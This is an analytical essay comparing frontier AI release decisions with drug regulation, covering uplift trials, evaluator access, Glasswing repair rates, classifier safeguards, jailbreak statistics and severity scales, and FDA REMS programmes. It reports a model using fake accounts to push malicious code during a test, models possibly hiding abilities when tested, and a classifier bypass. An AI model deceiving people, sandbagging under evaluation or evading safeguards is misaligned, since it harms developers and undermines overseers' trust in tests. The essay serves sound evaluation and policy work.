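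The AI models were weakest at assembling DNA, where they often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, the people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Drug companies distinguish between finding no effect and ruling one out. A company that wants to show its drug is no worse than an existing one has to say in advance how large a difference would matter and recruit enough patients to exclude it. A developer that wants to show its model gives novices little help should do the same. Suppose 6% of novices succeed with or without AI, and researchers want a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling at the usual confidence level. They would need roughly 700 people in each group, while Hong and colleagues had 77 in one and 76 in the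 other. Easier tasks would require fewer participants, since more of them would succeed, but those tasks would also be less like the ones that pose the real danger.

Even a much larger trial in the summer of 2025 would not have shown that the models of 2026 were safe. The participants used systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and better models may make fewer of the mistakes that held people back. Users are also getting better at asking models for help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, particularly once developers connect models to specialised biology software or automated laboratories.

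### Newer results and tests on a screen

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) found far more uplift for work done on a computer. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Four of the eight sets of tasks also had scores for experts with internet access, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of those four.

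The two studies need not conflict. Drug researchers often measure a stand-in for the outcome they care about, such as cholesterol instead of heart attacks, and a drug can improve the stand-in without helping the patient. Similarly, answering difficult biology questions is a stand-in for doing the laboratory work, which is itself a stand-in for making a weapon. The models of 2025 evidently helped much more with the questions than with the laboratory work.

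Zhang also found that models working alone often did better than novices who used them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. If later models need less skilful prompting, their users could do better even where the models have no new knowledge.

At least one developer, Anthropic, has more recent evidence. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a critic in October that the company's strict biological safeguards were partly due to "concerning results in bio uplift trials" (reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz, 2026). He gave no figures, so readers cannot compare these trials with the one in Boston.

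Uplift trials are slow by the standards of AI, but they may be fast enough to finish before a model is widely released. The laboratory work in Boston took eight weeks, and Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for nine weeks before the public got Fable 5. A developer that prepared a trial in advance could run it while vetted customers use the model, and make the result a condition of wider release.

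### Why tests can understate a model's ability

A test can miss some of what a model can do. AISI let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens, the short chunks of text that models read and write, in each attempt on its networks. The model was still improving when it reached that limit, and AISI expects it would have got further with a larger budget. A toxicologist whose results were still changing at the highest dose would test a higher one. Doing the same with an AI model means paying for more computing, and a well-funded attacker may be willing to spend more than the evaluator was.

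A test can also be too easy to show the limits of what a model can do. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the release in June. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tried had solved, and METR (2026) reported that it could not use these tasks to set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR still judged Mythos 5 unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on the trend from earlier models and on a little information from Anthropic.

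Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, acting more cautiously than in ordinary use or hiding an ability. Toxicologists do not have this problem with drugs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), its August assessment of the dangers from its own models, lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden capabilities.

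A dispute in October showed how hard it is to interpret a model's test results. During one of AISI's tests, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models knew they were being tested. If the models knew, their better results are weak evidence of how they will behave for customers. More tests of the same kind would not settle the disagreement. Evaluators would need to make tests harder to distinguish from real work, or examine what goes on inside the model.

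### What outside evaluators get to see

Whether evaluators can look inside a model depends on the developer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, complain that outsiders often get little access, little information and only days to work. AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example. In January 2026 they proposed three access levels:

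| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black box: evaluators send requests and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey box: they also see some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White box: they see all the internals and can retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

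The levels are meant to define "appropriate" access, which the European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for but leaves undefined. More access creates risks, because an evaluator who can retrain a model or study its classifiers learns how to defeat its safeguards, and one who works for several developers may carry secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks with confidentiality agreements, restricted accounts and systems that let evaluators run analyses without obtaining the weights.

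By this scale, evaluators of a model like Mythos need AL3 access. METR had less when it assessed a later version, Mythos 5.1, in September. METR (2026) lists ten business days of access through Anthropic's interface, with the model's reasoning visible, along with scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Charnock and colleagues count visible reasoning as black-box access, so METR had AL1 access to the model itself, though the information it received was closer to AL2. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR signed off on the final text.

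For METR's October review of Anthropic's August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had even less to work from. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* was based only on the company's internal version of the report. They considered the risk that a model would pursue aims its developer never intended and cause a catastrophe. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call this risk low as of July, but mainly because its models were not capable enough, and less because of their training or the company's safeguards. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

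This makes capability tests more important. The argument that a model is safe because it cannot do much harm no longer applies when a more capable model arrives. If the tests understate what the new model can do, nobody will notice that the argument has failed.

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, but it redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. A drug company, by contrast, cannot veto the FDA's review of its drug and must hand over all its animal and human data.

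METR had much better access for its next assessment, which concerned models that speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's.

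### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The FDA considers both whether a drug works and what harm it does, while evaluations of dangerous capabilities cover only harm. If a model could do great damage and nobody has measured its benefits, a regulator cannot say whether wider access is worth the risk.

Project Glasswing, which gave vetted organisations Mythos so that they could repair their software, should be a good source of evidence about benefits. By November, figures were available for repairs as well as discoveries, at least for open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Anthropic reports flaws in this software to the volunteers and companies that maintain it, and keeps a public record. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings in this record and marked only 217 as fixed. VulnCheck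 sells data on software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's own dashboard and found them correct but incomplete. As of 2 November, the dashboard and the record showed:

| Anthropic's findings in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
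| Reported to maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in the public record | 217 |

Dividing the smallest number by the largest gives a repair rate of 0.6%, while dividing known repairs by reported flaws gives 12%. The higher figure better shows how maintainers respond to reports, since they cannot fix flaws they don't know about. The lower one is closer to the share of the model's output that has led to safer software so far. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco found and quietly repaired in their own products, which could be a large part of the benefit.

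Anthropic says that 94.2% of the checked findings were genuine. But the firms had checked only about a sixth of the total, and Anthropic counts a finding as genuine even if it is a duplicate or the maintainers do not intend to fix it. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine.

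Human labour still seems to be the main obstacle. Anthropic calls human checking "the rate limiting step", and it has confirmed flaws that it has not had the capacity to report. KIberblick runs a much smaller AI search for flaws, and a person verifies each one before a maintainer sees it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and 80% are now fixed. Flaws are also easier to fix when an organisation controls the software. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

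The number of repairs is still only an indirect measure of whether fewer attacks succeed. Users have to install each update, and until they do, attackers can study it to learn what the flaw was. Some flaws would also have been found anyway. Between early September and early November, the number of findings that Anthropic marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600, so other people were evidently finding many of the same flaws.

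To get closer to actual attacks, VulnCheck tracked 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the flaws are not very useful to attackers, but it could equally mean that defenders fixed the dangerous ones in time. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing what would have happened if nobody had used Mythos.

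### How to test whether defenders benefit

Anthropic could run a controlled trial to measure how much Mythos helps open-source projects. Some projects have to wait anyway, because Anthropic cannot check and report flaws as fast as Mythos finds them. It could choose at random which of the projects that want help get it first, and use the others as a control group until their turn came. The control group should get the same amount of engineers' time and the best publicly available model. Otherwise, the measured benefit of Mythos would include improvements that extra attention or an ordinary model could have achieved.

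Independent testers would search both groups' software for serious flaws at a date fixed in advance, without knowing which projects had used Mythos. They should count the flaws that remain, because counting the flaws found would favor a model that produces many reports, even if few lead to repairs. Suppose using Mythos reduced the share of projects in which testers find a serious flaw from 50% to 35%. A trial with about 225 projects in each group would have a 90% chance of detecting that difference. That is about 450 projects in total, and Anthropic has already reported flaws to 680.

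Software complicates the design because many projects share components, so a repair in one group can also protect projects in the other and make the benefit look smaller than it is. Vaccine trials have the same problem, since vaccines also protect the neighbours of vaccinated people, and researchers often deal with it by randomising whole villages. Researchers testing a model could likewise put projects that share important components into the same group.

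Such a trial would show whether Mythos helps the projects that get it, but deciding whether to open the model to everyone requires comparing general access with the restricted programme already in place. If most of the benefit comes from repairs to a few hundred widely used programs, vetted access already provides it, and public release adds risk for little gain. The gain from wider access could be large, however, if thousands of small firms have flaws in their own software that no Glasswing partner will ever look at. A developer could test this by first offering the model to a random sample of those firms.

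## Testing whether safeguards hold

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The two models have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Vetted partners get Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted, while the public gets Fable 5 with extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic did the same in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, according to the *System Card* (2026) for those models.

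Anyone who gets past Fable 5's safeguards has something close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic also treats the model as able to help people make known biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of its threshold for new ones, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. The decision to release Fable 5 to everyone therefore depended on Anthropic's judgement of its safeguards.

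Drug regulators face a similar problem with opioid tablets that are hard to crush or dissolve. The active ingredient is just as addictive, so the FDA expects laboratories to try to get around the tablet's protections. It calls tablets that resist these attempts "abuse-deterrent", though people can still abuse them.

### What happens to a risky request

Anthropic uses classifiers because a model trained to decline dangerous requests sometimes answers them anyway. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival one. When a classifier detects such a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests, though it may find them only after the model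 has helped the attacker.

If the classifiers work, an attacker gets no more help than Opus 4.8 would give, and Opus 4.8 was already public. The hard part is deciding what to block, because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
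| High-risk dual use | Test attacks on a company's network, writing exploits, finding flaws that other public models miss | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow |

A security firm that attacks a client's network with permission may send an AI model the same requests as a criminal. A classifier cannot reliably tell the two apart from the text alone, so Anthropic plans to block both until it has better ways to limit such help to known users.

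Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous request has to look very innocent to get through. Anthropic calls this blocked share of low-risk requests a "safety margin". Doctors make the same trade-off when they lower the cutoff on a screening test, so that it misses fewer sick people but wrongly flags more healthy ones. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch.

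False alarms can easily outnumber real detections because most requests are harmless. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is malicious, and that a classifier catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 malicious ones and about 10,000 harmless ones.

At launch, Fable 5's classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but they affected some users much more than others. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports results from Vals AI, which tests models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the classifiers blocked. The score fell to 55.56% when blocked questions counted as failures, so the classifiers must have blocked more than a third of the questions. The same change lowered the score on Vals AI's overall index by only 0.22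 percentage points. The classifiers therefore made little difference to most users, but scientists often got their answers from Opus 4.8, the weaker model.

A test of safeguards should also measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refused every request would pass any test of resistance to jailbreaks. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals survive common jailbreak techniques.

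### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classifies jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifiers should have blocked, but the answer falls within the safety margin, so it is unlikely to help an attacker. A narrow harmful jailbreak makes the model do one specific dangerous thing. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. At the end of June, Anthropic considered all reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 to be minor.

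Universal jailbreaks matter most because a serious cyberattack takes many steps. In *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, mtslive points out that careful prompting might get one forbidden answer out of Fable 5, but avoiding detection throughout a 32-step network attack, like the one in AISI's simulation, is much harder.

How much harder safeguards make a multi-step attack depends on whether the attacker can retry refused requests. Suppose a jailbreak works on three-quarters of requests, a 32-step attack needs one successful request per step, and the outcomes are independent. The chance of completing the attack without a refusal is 0.75³², or about 1 in 10,000. If the attacker can try each step up to five times, the chance of completing it rises to about 97%. The number of steps therefore protects people only if somebody notices the refusals and closes the account. An attacker can also use other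 tools for the easy steps and use the jailbreak only for the few that need it.

Anthropic and outside testers tested the safeguards before the launch. In ordinary cybersecurity tests, the classifiers prevented Fable 5 from making any progress, but these tests included no attempts to evade the classifiers. One outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on single requests for help with cyberattacks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. Anthropic also offered rewards for jailbreaks, but outsiders found no universal one in more than 1,000 hours of work. According to Quartz, Anthropic said the US government, AISI and other organisations had also spent thousands of hours attacking the models without finding a universal jailbreak.

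These results are encouraging, but 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak is still compatible with testers finding one every 330 hours or so. This estimate uses the rule of three and assumes that testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate. For one person, 330 hours is about eight weeks of full-time work. Split among 1,000 equally skilled people, it is about 20 minutes each.

AISI's result is more worrying because it had made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief initial testing period. When a patient is still alive at the end of a trial, medical researchers' standard practice is to record how long the patient has survived so far, without assuming that the patient will never die. Similarly, an unfinished attack on a model shows only that success takes longer than the testers had. Anthropic acknowledged the general point, writing in the system card that breaking the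 cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

### The bypass that Amazon reported

Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report prompted a government order that led Anthropic to take both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for some US organisations after the government approved this on 26 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

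Anthropic repeated the work with weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, among others, could identify the same flaws. Every model that Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit demonstration:

| Developer | Weaker models that produced the same demonstration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three versions of Opus (4.6 to 4.8), Sonnet 4.6 and the small Haiku 4.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 |
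| Moonshot | Kimi K2.7 |

The weaker models served as a control group, and compared with them, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work and none of the abilities specific to Mythos.

The comparison is good, but it covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained. A technique that gets a model to find easy flaws might also get it to find hard ones. To check, testers would have to try the technique on flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models cannot. It would also be better if someone other than Anthropic published the results, since the company badly wanted its models back online.

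Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company said that in the remaining cases, the model might give some information, but too little to help an attacker. CAISI researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also attributes this verdict to Anthropic.

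The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not quantify the increase. If the company was right that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, the fix hindered honest programmers and did little to improve security directly. It could still be worthwhile if attackers would otherwise have built on the bypass to do something worse.

### What a 99% block rate means

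Suppose that safeguards block each attempt 99% of the time and that the attempts are independent. The chance that they block all of 100 attempts is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so at least one succeeds with a probability of about 63%. The table shows the chance of at least one success for other block rates and numbers of attempts:

| Block rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
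|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Such rates are realistic. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In November 2026, the estimate was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 76% for Astra and 99.7% for Neon.

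But real attempts are not independent. Suppose that 1% of jailbreak techniques always work and the other 99% never do. The average block rate is still 99%, but someone who picks one technique at random and uses it 100 times has only a 1% chance of success. Someone who tries 100 different techniques has about a 63% chance, as they would if attempts were independent.

Skilled attackers can improve their odds by learning which attempts almost worked and refining them. Developers also learn from these attempts, and can close an account after a few suspicious requests. A safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts may be adequate if an attacker gets five attempts before losing the account, but nearly useless if the attacker can open a thousand accounts.

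The figure for the Amazon technique is also weak evidence about other techniques. Anthropic trained the new classifier to stop that particular behaviour, so the 99% resembles a vaccine's success against the strain its makers used to develop it. An attacker who knows that the technique no longer works will try another. To estimate how well the classifier would do against new techniques, testers should use ones that its developers have never seen. They should report the results for each technique separately, because an average over 50 techniques could hide one that works every time.

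### The cost of finding a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, used a measure that takes repeated attempts into account. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The researchers broke known jailbreaks into their basic components, wrote software to recombine them, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. The approximate costs were as follows:

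| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |

For cyberattacks alone, the cost for Grok 4.5 fell to $24. These figures assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

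Even $14,000 is a small sum for a ransomware gang, so the results for the two strongest models are far from a guarantee. Less than a week after FAR.AI published them, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mentioned a universal jailbreak that had made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI. The two findings are compatible because FAR.AI had tested a sample of known techniques, not everything a skilled attacker might invent.

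FAR.AI's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), sets a Minimal Standard based on attacks that some developers already withstand. A model that fails it is open to attacks with known defences, but one that meets it may still be insecure. A regulator could therefore block a release because the model failed, but meeting the standard would not be enough to justify approval.

### Scoring how bad a jailbreak is

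When Amazon reported its bypass, developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious it was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) notes that the project looks at a jailbreak's outcomes and impact, and not merely at whether one is possible. Anthropic published an early draft in July, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

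| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Even experts work much faster |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | An attack works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

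According to SecurityBrief UK, the four scores add up to an initial rating, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the initial rating, for example if no quick fix exists, but they cannot lower it.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use. The gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have been serious. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score zero today. The Amazon bypass would probably also get CJS-0, since weaker models could do everything the report described.

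This is a sensible way to measure the effect of a single jailbreak. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls for measuring harmful uplift against what conventional tools already allow. But a baseline that rises with each release can hide a gradual increase in danger. If each developer releases a model slightly more dangerous than its competitors' models, each can truthfully say that its own adds little. After ten releases, the public may have a model that nobody would have approved at the start.

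Drug researchers call a similar problem "biocreep". If regulators approve each new drug for being almost as good as the last one, they can eventually approve one that barely works. They can reduce this risk by comparing new drugs with the best established treatment. AI evaluators could keep a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in January 2026, and report the gain over both that baseline and current tools.

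The draft also gives more weight to helping experts than to helping novices. That may be wrong for some threats, because there are far more novices and they have more to gain. mtslive argues that a Mythos-level model adds much more danger when an amateur uses it than when a state with hundreds of hacking experts does.

A jailbreak's discoverability score can also change suddenly. It is zero while a trusted researcher keeps the jailbreak secret, but rises to the maximum once someone posts it online. Reviewers should therefore calculate the rating as if the jailbreak had already leaked, and use that rating when deciding how quickly to fix the problem.

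Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale but object that developers still grade reports about their own models. A developer that promotes its safeguards has a reason to call a jailbreak minor. Some developers also make reporting hard. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Anthropic lets anyone report cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 without a confidentiality agreement, but its programme for chemical and biological jailbreaks requires one.

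One proposal would have developers publish their grading rules and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and published statistics would include the overrulings. Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive reports, grade them and warn every affected developer. Software security has had a body that does much of this since 1988.

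The idea of a common score has spread since July. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal with older methods for ranking software flaws, including the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In November the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed a CVSS-style rating. The rating is based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's capabilities, how broad it is and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

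A developer or regulator would have to attach a consequence to each level before using scores to decide whether to stop a release. It might, for instance, suspend general access after a confirmed CJS-4 jailbreak until outside testers have checked the fix.

### What evidence each step would need

Developers have already published parts of a scheme for deciding when to widen access. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how its members set capability thresholds, test whether a model has reached them and add safeguards if it has. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, assigns safeguards to each stage. The company isolates models during research, tests their alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developers intend) and monitors them closely during internal use, and adds protection against misuse when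 customers get access. Anthropic has promised the US government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, so that officials can test them before broad release.

Releasing a model's weights openly requires a different kind of evidence, because users can remove the safeguards. The developer would have to show that the model cannot do serious harm without them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) shows how to make this argument for cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways the model could cause harm, chooses test tasks to represent each one, and explains why the results support the claim that the model lacks the dangerous ability. For open weights, evaluators should run those tests after retraining the model to be as dangerous as they can make it.

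Published proposals cover capabilities and safeguards in much more detail than they cover benefits or the results that should stop a release. In the table, "published" marks a developer's stated practice or a proposal in a named source, and "inferred" marks an entry that follows from the evidence and the comparison with drug trials.

| Evidence | For internal use | For vetted users | For general access | For open weights |
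|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Tests against thresholds set in advance (published: Frontier Model Forum) | Outside tests with full access to the model's internals after a step change in capability (published: Charnock and colleagues) | Government tests before broad release (published: Anthropic) | A case that the model lacks dangerous cyber abilities (published: *Safety case template for frontier AI*), even after hostile retraining (inferred) |
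| Safeguards | Isolation during research, then alignment tests and close monitoring (published: OpenAI) | 30-day data retention (published: Anthropic) and security requirements for partners (published: Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*) | FAR.AI's Minimal Standard (published: *AI Security Leaderboard*), plus a set number of hours of expert attack (inferred) | Only safeguards that survive retraining count (inferred) |
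| Monitoring results from the previous step | Any attempts by the model to escape isolation during research (inferred) | Harmful actions and security breaches during internal use (inferred) | Accidents, misuse and false alarms among vetted users (inferred) | Jailbreaks and actual misuse during months of general access (inferred) |
| Benefit | Useful work that a weaker model cannot do (inferred) | Signs that partners can repair flaws as well as find them (inferred) | A gain beyond what vetted access already provides (inferred) | A gain that hosted access cannot provide, such as use on private computers (inferred) |
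| Result that would block the move | An escape from isolation that the developer cannot explain and prevent (inferred) | A security weakness that could let outsiders steal the model or use a partner's access (inferred) | An unrepaired universal jailbreak, or any jailbreak rated CJS-3 or higher (inferred) | Substantial uplift over tools that anyone can already get, and over a fixed earlier baseline (inferred) |

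## Restricting who may use a drug or a model

Eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its successor, Mythos 5.2, is still open only to users the company has vetted, while the public gets Fable 5.2. Some drugs likewise stay restricted for years after the FDA approves them, and researchers have had time to check whether several of those restrictions work.

### How a REMS works

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 gave the FDA the power to require a REMS. The agency can require one before approval if a drug's benefits would not outweigh its risks without it, or later if new safety information emerges. The FDA's guidance document *REMS* explains the six factors the agency weighs: the number of likely users, the seriousness of the disease, the expected benefit, the length of treatment, the seriousness and frequency of the side effects, and whether the active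 ingredient is new.

Many of these programmes only inform people. Of about 75 in force in late 2014, 36 consisted of letters, websites and fact sheets, according to *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*. The other 39 included "elements to assure safe use", which are conditions on prescribing, dispensing or taking the drug. The FDA can require:

- training or certification for the doctors who prescribe the drug
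- certification for the pharmacies or hospitals that dispense it
- use only in certain places, such as hospitals
- proof of a safe condition, such as a laboratory result, before each supply
- monitoring of each patient
- enrolment of each patient in a registry

The conditions must fit the specific risk and must not burden patients unduly, especially those with life-threatening diseases or poor access to health care. The manufacturer runs the programme under a plan the FDA has approved. It must also assess how well the programme is working, at a minimum after 18 months, after three years and in the seventh year.

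Such assessments are difficult. In July 2013, six years after the law passed, the FDA held a public meeting partly to ask doctors, patients and manufacturers how to do them.

### Thalidomide and isotretinoin

Thalidomide caused severe limb defects and other damage in about 10,000 children whose mothers took it during pregnancy in the late 1950s and early 1960s. In 1998 the FDA approved it for a complication of leprosy, on condition that the manufacturer restrict its distribution. The restrictions became a REMS in 2010, and most US patients now take the drug for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. A woman who could become pregnant gets it as follows:

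1. Her doctor, who must be certified, explains the danger and enrols her in the programme. Both sign an agreement.
2. She has two negative pregnancy tests, the second within 24 hours before the prescription, and uses two forms of contraception.
3. She and the doctor answer survey questions, and the doctor obtains an authorisation number for that prescription.
4. A certified pharmacy confirms the authorisation and dispenses at most 28 days' supply, with no automatic refills.
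5. She takes another test every week for the first four weeks, then every four weeks, or every two if her periods are irregular.

Exposed pregnancies have been very rare in the United States, while doctors in Brazil, where leprosy is much more common, have continued to see affected babies. But myeloma mainly affects older people, so few US patients could become pregnant. It is therefore hard to say how much of the low number of exposed pregnancies is due to the programme.

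Isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, is a harder test, because many of its patients are young women. Since 2006 a programme called iPLEDGE has registered every patient, prescriber and pharmacy and required monthly pregnancy tests. It replaced a simpler scheme in which doctors put a sticker on the prescription to confirm a negative test. Shin and colleagues (2011) compared the two schemes in a large US health system and found 3.1 pregnancies exposed to the drug per 1,000 courses of treatment under the sticker scheme and 2.7 under iPLEDGE, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

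Nationally, reports to the FDA of pregnancies during isotretinoin treatment fell from 768 in 2006 to between 218 and 310 a year after 2011 (Tkachenko et al., 2019). Those numbers depend on how many people file reports, though, and 2006 was the year iPLEDGE started looking for pregnancies.

Neither study compares iPLEDGE with having no programme, which might be much worse. They suggest that the more elaborate registry achieved little more than the sticker scheme. A pharmacy that confirms a pregnancy test still cannot confirm that a couple uses contraception at home. The registry has also caused some patients to miss treatment, when a switch to a new website in December 2021 locked out many doctors, pharmacists and patients.

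### How the clozapine restriction ended

Many psychiatrists consider clozapine the most effective drug for schizophrenia, and it lowers the risk of suicide. It can also cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of certain white blood cells that can lead to fatal infections. Its REMS required prescribers, pharmacies and patients to enrol, and required reports of each patient's blood counts.

The FDA can remove a REMS once the drug's benefits outweigh its risks without one (Healio, 2017). At a joint public meeting in November 2024, two of the agency's advisory committees voted 14 to 1 that the REMS for clozapine was unnecessary. In February 2025 the FDA stopped expecting people to take part in the programme. The agency formally removed it on 13 June (FDA, 2025).

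ASCP, a society of psychopharmacologists, warned its members that clozapine still carried a risk of severe neutropenia, and the FDA still recommends the blood tests. But a pharmacy can now dispense the drug without seeing a result, and a doctor can decide what to do when a patient misses a test. The FDA had in effect decided that compulsory reporting added too little protection to justify the trouble it caused.

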